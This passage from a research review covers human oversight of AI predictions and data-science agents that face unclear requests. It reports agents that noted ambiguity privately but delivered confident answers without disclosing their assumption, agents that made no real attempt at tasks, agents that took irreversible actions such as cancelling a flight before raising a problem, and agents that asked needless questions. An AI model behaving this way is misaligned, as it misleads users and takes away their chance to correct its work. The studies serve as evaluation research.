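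Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though each had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the disease that had no prediction. Participants in Bondi's experiment could not make this mistake, because each photograph raised only one question. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose 2 percentage points from baseline, compared with 13 points for the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the group who had used such tools also contained more doctors and older people.

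The design has weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have caused some of the later mistakes, though it doesn't explain why unneeded treatments returned to their old level. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would show some wrong predictions, so its overall results would probably be worse.

This matters for rules like CoDoC, which was tested on the assumption that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would any others. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician read 200 and made 24 of the 67 errors. If deferral raised the clinician's errors in the same proportion as in the survey, where they rose from 38% to 45%, the total would rise to about 71, still well below the 93 errors the clinician would make alone. The change in the kind of error is more worrying, because a hospital that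 tuned its rule to catch more disease could lose part of that gain.

No one appears to have repeated either deferral experiment exactly. The harm from wrong predictions is the more robust finding, since it appeared with camera-trap photographs, distorted images and hospital cases. The benefit of announcing a deferral has so far been shown in only one task.

### When people and models do better together

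*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

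| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

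The prediction-set trial by Cresswell and colleagues fits this pattern. On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who saw its prediction sets. On the object task, all three groups of people were more accurate than the model. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so AI probably does better alone in more cases now.

In the meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. This is a reason not to expect much from adding a percentage to the screen, but it doesn't prove that such information is useless. The experiments varied enormously, and the meta-analysis treated all displays of confidence alike, whether the probabilities were well or badly calibrated.

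The meta-analysis provides less evidence about deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice on every case and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it remains unclear whether dividing the work is better.

### Reading percentages, ranges, sets and warnings

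A prediction set doesn't tell its reader which answer to choose. Suppose a loan officer would give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying on time, 33% of repaying late and 17% of defaulting, and the model's 90% set contains only "late" and "default". The officer could read it in several ways, each based on a strategy that Hullman and colleagues describe:

- An officer who applies the 90% to this applicant and divides it in the original proportions arrives at 60% for late repayment, 30% for default and 10% for repayment on time.
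- An officer who rules out everything outside the set and treats the rest as equally likely arrives at 50% each for late repayment and default.
- A cautious officer plans for the worst outcome in the set, which is default.

The first officer mistakenly treats an average guarantee as an individual one. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers make this mistake when they take a 95% confidence interval to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The third reading is best for limiting the worst-case loss, but a bank that followed it would turn down many good borrowers. A calibrated probability is easier to use, because the bank can weigh it directly against the costs of each kind of error.

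In the image-labelling study, some people who saw probabilities said they trusted labels above about 50%, while some who saw sets of labels treated them as rankings and concentrated on the labels at the top. On distorted photographs, 48% of the people shown sets took all their answers from the display, compared with 25% of those shown ten answers and 3% of those shown one. A long list seems to discourage people from looking elsewhere, which is risky when the true answer may not be on it.

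Participants also overestimated what the displays were worth. When Zhang and colleagues asked how much they would pay to have the same display in another round, the average offers were between $1.70 and $1.84, but the displays had raised earnings by only $0.86 to $0.98. Participants shown prediction sets gained the most from their display but did not offer the most for it.

A verbal warning such as "the model defers" is simpler than a set or a percentage, but the two deferral experiments show that its meaning depends on what else is on the screen. None of these studies compared percentages, ranges, sets and verbal warnings on the same task, so they can't establish which is best.

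These experiments were also too short to measure whether people stop paying attention to frequent warnings. Participants in Bondi's experiment saw the deferral message 40 times in about half an hour, and the clinicians saw theirs in only three cases. A loan officer might see such a message every day for years. The officer might start to ignore it or, as the results for experienced clinicians tentatively suggest, learn what it means. A bank could find out by tracking its officers' accuracy on deferred cases each month.

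Repeatedly seeing doubtful cases may also change how people regard the model as a whole. For *In Automation We Trust* (2020), Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues had people check the labels that a simulated image classifier had given to 25 images, then measured their trust in its later work. Some people saw only high-confidence images, some only low-confidence images, and others a mixture. The researchers also compared seven ways of displaying uncertainty, from no display to a map of the whole image collection. People who had checked only high-confidence images later changed fewer labels and reported more trust. The choice of images appeared to matter more than the display. An officer who reviews only deferred applications sees the model at its least certain, and may come to distrust it on applications that it handles well. Adding some routine cases to the queue could correct that impression,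 and would also serve as the random check that Amazon's review service allowed.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that people can make good use of such information. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had confirmed in writing that they understood what a deferral meant, and they were free to choose any treatment, but they still missed more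 of the treatments patients needed.

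## Whether AI agents that build models ask when the task is unclear

A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code to build a predictive model from a written request. The request may leave unclear what to predict or how success will be measured. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such requests. The agents usually chose one interpretation and delivered a working model without inviting the user to correct the choice.

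### Doubt about the task itself

With an AutoML system such as AutoGluon, the user names the column to predict before the search for a model begins. A data-science agent receives a request in ordinary language and works out the target itself. It opens the files, looks at the columns and writes a program that prepares the data, trains a model and scores it on held-out rows. It runs the program, reads any error messages and revises the code until it has a file of predictions in the required format.

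Suppose a bank asks an agent to predict bad loans. The bank's table has one column for loans that fell 90 days behind and another for loans the bank wrote off. If the agent picks the wrong column, the model may still be accurate and well calibrated for that column. The members of an ensemble will agree, and prediction sets will contain the recorded outcome as often as they should. These methods measure uncertainty about predictions for the chosen column, so they can't detect that it is the wrong column. More rows would not help either, so someone at the bank has to tell the agent which kind of bad loan matters.

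Stoisser and colleagues describe the problem with a set, $\mathcal{C}(o)$. Here $o$ is everything the agent can see, meaning the request and the data, and the set contains every combination of target and measure of success that fits it. An ideal agent follows one rule:

$$\text{ask} \iff |\mathcal{C}(o)| > 1$$

If the measure of success is clear, the bank's request leaves two possibilities, so the agent should ask.

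### Two columns that could both be the target

For the first part of their test, Stoisser and colleagues took 51 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark of modelling tasks on tables, and made an unclear version of each. In one task, which is about hourly bicycle rentals, the original request is to predict "count", the column of total rentals. The table also has columns for rentals by casual and registered riders. In the unclear version, those two columns are gone, the total is named "val_1", and the weather and calendar columns have names such as "f_01". The table also has a second possible target, "val_2", and the request is only to predict a "value".

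The researchers built val_2 from the real rental figures. They combined several columns that had little to do with rentals into one score per row, ranked the rows by that score, and assigned the rental figures in order, with the lowest figure going to the lowest-scoring row. They then added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well. In 40 of the 51 tasks, the model's scores on the two columns were within 0.05 of each other. None of the six automatic methods they tried for guessing the right column did significantly better than chance.

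With four invented hours, the columns might look like this:

| Hour | val_1 (true rentals) | val_2 (same figures, reordered) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 8 a.m. | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 1 p.m. | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| 10 p.m. | 60 | 200 | 260 |

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, assumed that the two columns held the casual and registered rentals of the original dataset, and it trained a random forest on their sum instead of choosing one. In the invented figures, such a model would predict 260 rentals at 10 p.m., when the true number was 60. The program ran without errors and produced a valid file, but its score fell from 0.937 on the clear version to 0.692. When the agent could ask one question first, the score returned to 0.937.

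A careful analyst might have noticed that both columns contain the same numbers in a different order, which would be unlikely if they were separate counts of two groups of riders. This arguably makes the ambiguity easier to spot than it would be in a real company's data.

### What five models did

The table shows average scores on the 51 tasks, where 0 is a simple baseline and 1 is the best known result. The last column is the share of unclear tasks on which the agent submitted valid predictions for the wrong target when it could not ask questions.

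| Model | Clear request | Unclear request | Unclear, one question allowed | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |

The error rates are a poor measure of the models' skill, because neither the request nor the data identified the right column. The true target was val_1 in 31 tasks and val_2 in 20, so an agent that always chose val_1 would have been wrong on 39% of tasks, the same as the best model.

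The more serious failure is that the agents rarely told the user about the ambiguity, even when they had written it down in their working notes. Stoisser and colleagues had a language model read each agent's notes and final answer. The notes explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, 42% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 30% of GPT-5.4's. The final answer presented the choice as an assumption that the user could correct in only 4% of GPT-5.4's runs and in none of the other models' runs.

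For every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, at least half of the final answers named the chosen target without inviting a correction. Users who knew the data well could have caught a wrong choice by reading these summaries closely, but not by only checking that the file had arrived.

### When the measure of success is missing

The second part of the test used 61 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions. Stoisser and colleagues left the target clear but removed every mention of how the organisers would score the predictions.

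One competition asks which requests for a free pizza will succeed and scores the answers by AUROC, which depends on how the model ranks the requests. Suppose a model gives a successful request a probability of 90% and an unsuccessful one 60%. These probabilities rank the two requests correctly, but if the model submits yes-or-no answers instead, both become "yes" and the pair counts as a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted yes-or-no answers when the measure was missing, and its score dropped from 0.589 to 0.340. After it received an answer about the measure, it scored 0.609.

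Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, less than in the first part. The agents optimised for the wrong measure in 5% to 18% of runs. Stoisser and colleagues add the runs in which an agent made no real attempt, for example by submitting the same prediction for every row, to get a silent-failure rate of 16% to 62%. This rate probably overstates the effect of ambiguity. When the agents could ask about the measure, the share of runs with no real attempt barely changed for four of the five models. For example, it went from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano and stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Something other than the missing measure must therefore explain most of these failures.

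### How much one answer helped

In the version with a question, the agent could explore the data but not train a model. It then had to write either one question of fewer than 50 words or "NONE". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.6, had the right answer and replied truthfully, but only to what the agent had asked.

On the tasks with an unclear target, this recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score. GPT-5.4 regained 0.20 of the 0.29 it had lost. The wrong-target rate fell to 4% or less for three models, but only to 18% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 24% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the unclear tasks, so some of its questions were probably about something other than the target. An agent that asks only about the file format, for example, can still train on the wrong column.

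### Asking too often and too seldom

Those results came from a prompt that let the agent ask one question. Stoisser and colleagues also tried a cautious prompt, in which they told the agent to ask only if it could not resolve the matter from the request and the data, and warned it of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell gives the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked, then the share of clear tasks, so a perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

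| Model | Target, open prompt | Target, cautious prompt | Measure, open prompt | Measure, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

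With the open prompt, most models asked about nearly everything. On the clear tasks in the first set, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about matters of taste. With the cautious prompt, models asked almost no needless questions, but they also stopped asking most of the useful ones about the measure of success. GPT-5.4 did not ask about a missing measure on any of the 61 tasks.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask, which is fair for GPT-5.4, its smaller version and Claude Haiku 4.5 but too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the cautious prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of tasks with an unclear target, 70% of those with an unclear measure and none of the clear ones. Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with unclear targets but not with unclear measures. The first set had about 50 clear tasks, so zero needless questions is still compatible with a true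 rate of up to about 6%.

Which mistake costs more depends on how often requests are unclear. Suppose a bank's staff send an agent 1,000 requests, 50 of them with an unclear target. A question takes five minutes to answer, a model for the wrong target wastes an eight-hour day, and an agent that doesn't ask guesses right half the time. The rates in the table then give these results:

| Model and prompt | Unclear requests it asks about | Needless questions | Staff hours lost |
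|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, open | 47 | 618 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4, cautious | 17 | 38 | 139 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, open | 49 | 485 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cautious | 47 | 0 | 16 |

With GPT-5.4, the bank would lose less time to hundreds of needless questions under the open prompt than to the wrong models that the cautious prompt lets through. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were unclear, the bank would instead lose more time under the open prompt, about 57 hours compared with 30 under the cautious one. The calculation also assumes that staff answer the six-hundredth question as carefully as the first. Under the open prompt, only 7% of GPT-5.4's questions would matter, and people might start to answer without reading them.

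### How far the test carries over

The researchers created the ambiguity by editing clear tasks. A real bank's table would have meaningful column names, and the agent might find earlier reports that settle the question. Real requests can also be unclear in several ways at once, which this test doesn't cover. Only the original competition's target counts as correct, so an agent can score low even if its reading was reasonable.

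The answerer was always available and always right, unlike most colleagues. But agents could ask only one question, and a longer conversation might have recovered more.

In the main condition, nobody invited the agents to ask questions. For the tasks with an unclear target, the instructions also required them to run the code themselves and produce the file. Guessing was therefore a natural response, and the wrong-target rates don't show that the agents failed to notice the problem. The missing warnings are harder to excuse, since an agent could have stated its assumption in one sentence of the final answer.

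All five models now have successors, which may ask at better moments. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both among the strongest models in the test, suggests that general ability alone does not determine when a model asks.

### Agents that act first and object later

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a broader set of tasks, such as changing a flight or preparing a document. The tasks required the same judgement about when to stop, although they did not focus on building models. Each of the 263 tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and another, changed in a single detail, that it should refuse or ask about. For instance, the request may lack necessary information, or a tool may fail halfway. In one task, the agent has to summarise a policy document from 2024, but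 a register lists the approved version as 2025.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $p$ gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The best result is better than it first appears, because an agent that handled each version correctly 77% of the time, independently of the other, would score about 59%. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro mishandled at least one version in about two out of five pairs.

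GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues found that how well a model abstained was largely independent of how well it completed tasks, so the problem may not go away as models improve. They ran each task only once per model. Language models generated the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 to be well designed.

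Some agents abstained too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one might cancel first, then find no suitable seat and report the problem after the traveller has lost the original flight. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure even if the final message is honest. A data-science agent could do similar damage by overwriting a bank's loan table before asking which records to keep. Ambig-DS avoided this problem by making agents ask before they trained anything.

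### Why an agent asks when the request is clear

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, looked inside small open models for the cause of needless questions. A clear request in their tests might be to send the draft addressed to Sam when the workspace contains exactly one such draft. Four of the five models asked a question on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, on 36%. The researchers deliberately chose models that asked too much, so these rates are not typical of language models.

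Researchers trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One detected whether the request was clear, and the other whether the model was about to ask a question. In four of the models, the first probe correctly classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask. Altering the activations that the first probe relied on did not change what the model did, but altering those that the second relied on turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into correct actions, depending on the model. A better detector of ambiguity would therefore not have solved the problem of needless questions in those four models.

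Ambig-DS reports the reverse case, in which Gemini 3 Flash often noted an ambiguity in its working notes but did not raise it with the user. In both studies, the relevant information was available inside the system but didn't determine whether the agent asked. Developers may therefore need to train the decision to ask separately from the ability to recognise an unclear request.

Prompts gave mixed results. The cautious prompt in Ambig-DS nearly eliminated needless questions, but in tests by Zavattari and colleagues, an instruction in the prompt increased the supervisor's workload. An automatic correction, applied only when the first probe read "clear" and the second read "about to ask", removed most of that workload. The supervisor was a fixed set of rules, though human reviewers largely agreed with its verdicts. Each workspace held only three items. The method requires access to a model's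 activations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

### Which warnings users act on

Even an agent that asks good questions will make some choices without asking, so the user has to find the bad choices. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that data-science agents now rarely make simple mistakes such as syntax errors, but that the agents' results often look finished while containing silent errors, such as a questionable assumption about the data or an unsuitable way of cleaning it.

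MUSE is a second agent that monitors the one building the model. It divides that agent's log into stages, summarises each stage at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to any that look suspicious. In one example, an agent that forecasts sales deletes every row with a missing value, including early records that could still be useful. The user can ask why the warning appeared and choose from several suggested repairs, or have MUSE recalculate a reported score.

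The evidence comes from a small experiment with 15 people in three groups of five. The first group saw only the first agent's raw log. The second saw summaries and the same kind of warnings but had no tools for acting on them. The third used MUSE. Each person had 30 minutes per task for two tasks, such as predicting food-delivery times or which customers would cancel a phone contract. A task counted as successful only if the whole pipeline was sound.

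| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average number of warnings fixed | no warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE users were significantly faster than those with the raw log, but not significantly faster than those with summaries and warnings. They fixed significantly more warnings than the group with summaries and warnings, but the two groups succeeded equally often, so the extra fixes may not have mattered much. The gap between five and nine successes is also weak evidence, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if all 20 tasks were independent.

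The most common warnings, 56% of the total, were about unchecked assumptions about what the data contained, but users seldom acted on them. Users requested seven revisions for problems of method, such as testing a model on a single split of the data, but only two for problems with the meaning of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on a warning when the fix is obvious and don't when it requires knowledge of the field. Users may therefore also fail to act on warnings about errors like a wrong target, which only someone who knows the model's purpose can correct.

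Chen and colleagues also caution that more questions could shift the burden to users who don't know enough to answer. They recommend that an agent explain why it proposes an action, which data it affects and how the choice may change the result. The bank's agent could explain that 800 loans fell 90 days behind and 150 were written off, and that a model that predicts late loans would flag more borrowers, some of whom would eventually repay. A loan officer can answer a question explained this way more easily than one about two column names.

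### Better models, less confidence

An older experiment, *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021), tested whether automation improves professionals' work when the task is clear. Thirty data scientists had 30 minutes to predict heart disease from a table of 303 patients. Half wrote code in a notebook, and half used AutoDS, an AutoML system that suggested settings and ranked up to eight finished pipelines.

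| | Notebook | AutoDS |
|---|---|---|
| People who made an error | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average AUROC of the final model | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The errors included scoring a model on its own training data and reporting the wrong measure. The AUROC comparison leaves out the seven people who made these errors, so it compares all the AutoDS users with only the more careful half of the notebook users. The difference in errors is a stronger result than the difference in AUROC, which is only 0.02. That is small for a table with so few rows, and the winner's curse may have added to it because AutoDS users could choose from a ranked list.

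AutoDS users were less confident in their models than notebook users, even though their models were at least as good. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trust a model more when they have put work into it. Some of the AutoDS users' caution was reasonable, since the system had made the decisions behind the model and several users wondered why. The notebook users' higher confidence is more worrying, because nearly half of them had made a mistake.

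Editing the code of an AutoDS pipeline by hand did not clearly help. Of the seven users who did this, two improved the pipeline's score, two submitted a slightly worse model and three went back to the original. Users who examined more pipelines tended to choose better ones, but this finding is fragile because the analysis covered 11 factors and only 15 people.

### How much of the work to automate

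Lindauer and colleagues argue that AutoML software is better at trying hundreds of settings, while people can set goals, contribute knowledge of the field and notice when a model looks too good to be true. Experts' time is scarce, so the system should ask for little of it. But their knowledge can reduce computation, especially when a model is so large that the budget allows only one training run. Lindauer and colleagues accept that a person may steer the system towards an unfair model, but they consider it "far more dangerous" to remove human oversight.

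Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work and reached a similar view. They found that people supplied knowledge of the field and made up for what the tools missed, and they recommend a partnership between user and software. They also want to drop the name "Auto-ML" because they consider complete automation infeasible. The interviews can't establish that, since they show what people contributed when working with the tools of 2019 and 2020, before language models could write and run a whole pipeline. The researchers also recruited nine of the 16 participants through personal connections.

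The case for fuller automation starts with people who have no data scientist to work with. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, argue that most of the public lacks the expertise to use machine learning fully, so the ideal system would work without human involvement if necessary. They compare this to chess, where an early program relied on about 50 rules from human experts, but AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and strong players now study such programs' moves. People might likewise come to learn more about a task from AutoML than they contribute to it. The AutoDS experiment supports part of this case, because automation prevented mistakes that professionals made when working by hand.

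The two positions overlap. Khuat and colleagues want to remove the need for human involvement but keep the option, and they doubt that people will ever give up oversight. They expect defining the problem and understanding its context to be the last stage that needs people. Lindauer and colleagues are happy to automate the search for a good model. The two groups disagree mainly about the long-term goal, since Khuat and colleagues want a system that can work alone, while Lindauer and colleagues want a lasting collaboration between people and the system.

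Ambig-DS supports keeping a person involved in defining the problem. A more capable agent could notice more often that a request is unclear, and might find the missing information in a company's documents. But if only the person who made the request knows it, the agent has to ask.

Lindauer and colleagues hoped that language models would let experts describe their goals in their own words. Data-science agents now offer this, but they lack a safeguard of older AutoML systems, which would not start until the user named a target column. An agent could restore it by stating its chosen target and measure, much as the Automatic Statistician's reports stated a model's assumptions, and waiting for approval before training. If each approval took one minute, the bank's 1,000 requests would take about 17 hours, roughly the same as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's well-timed questions and far less than with either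 prompt for GPT-5.4. The saving depends on users reading what they approve, but participants in the MUSE study rarely acted on warnings about the meaning of their data.
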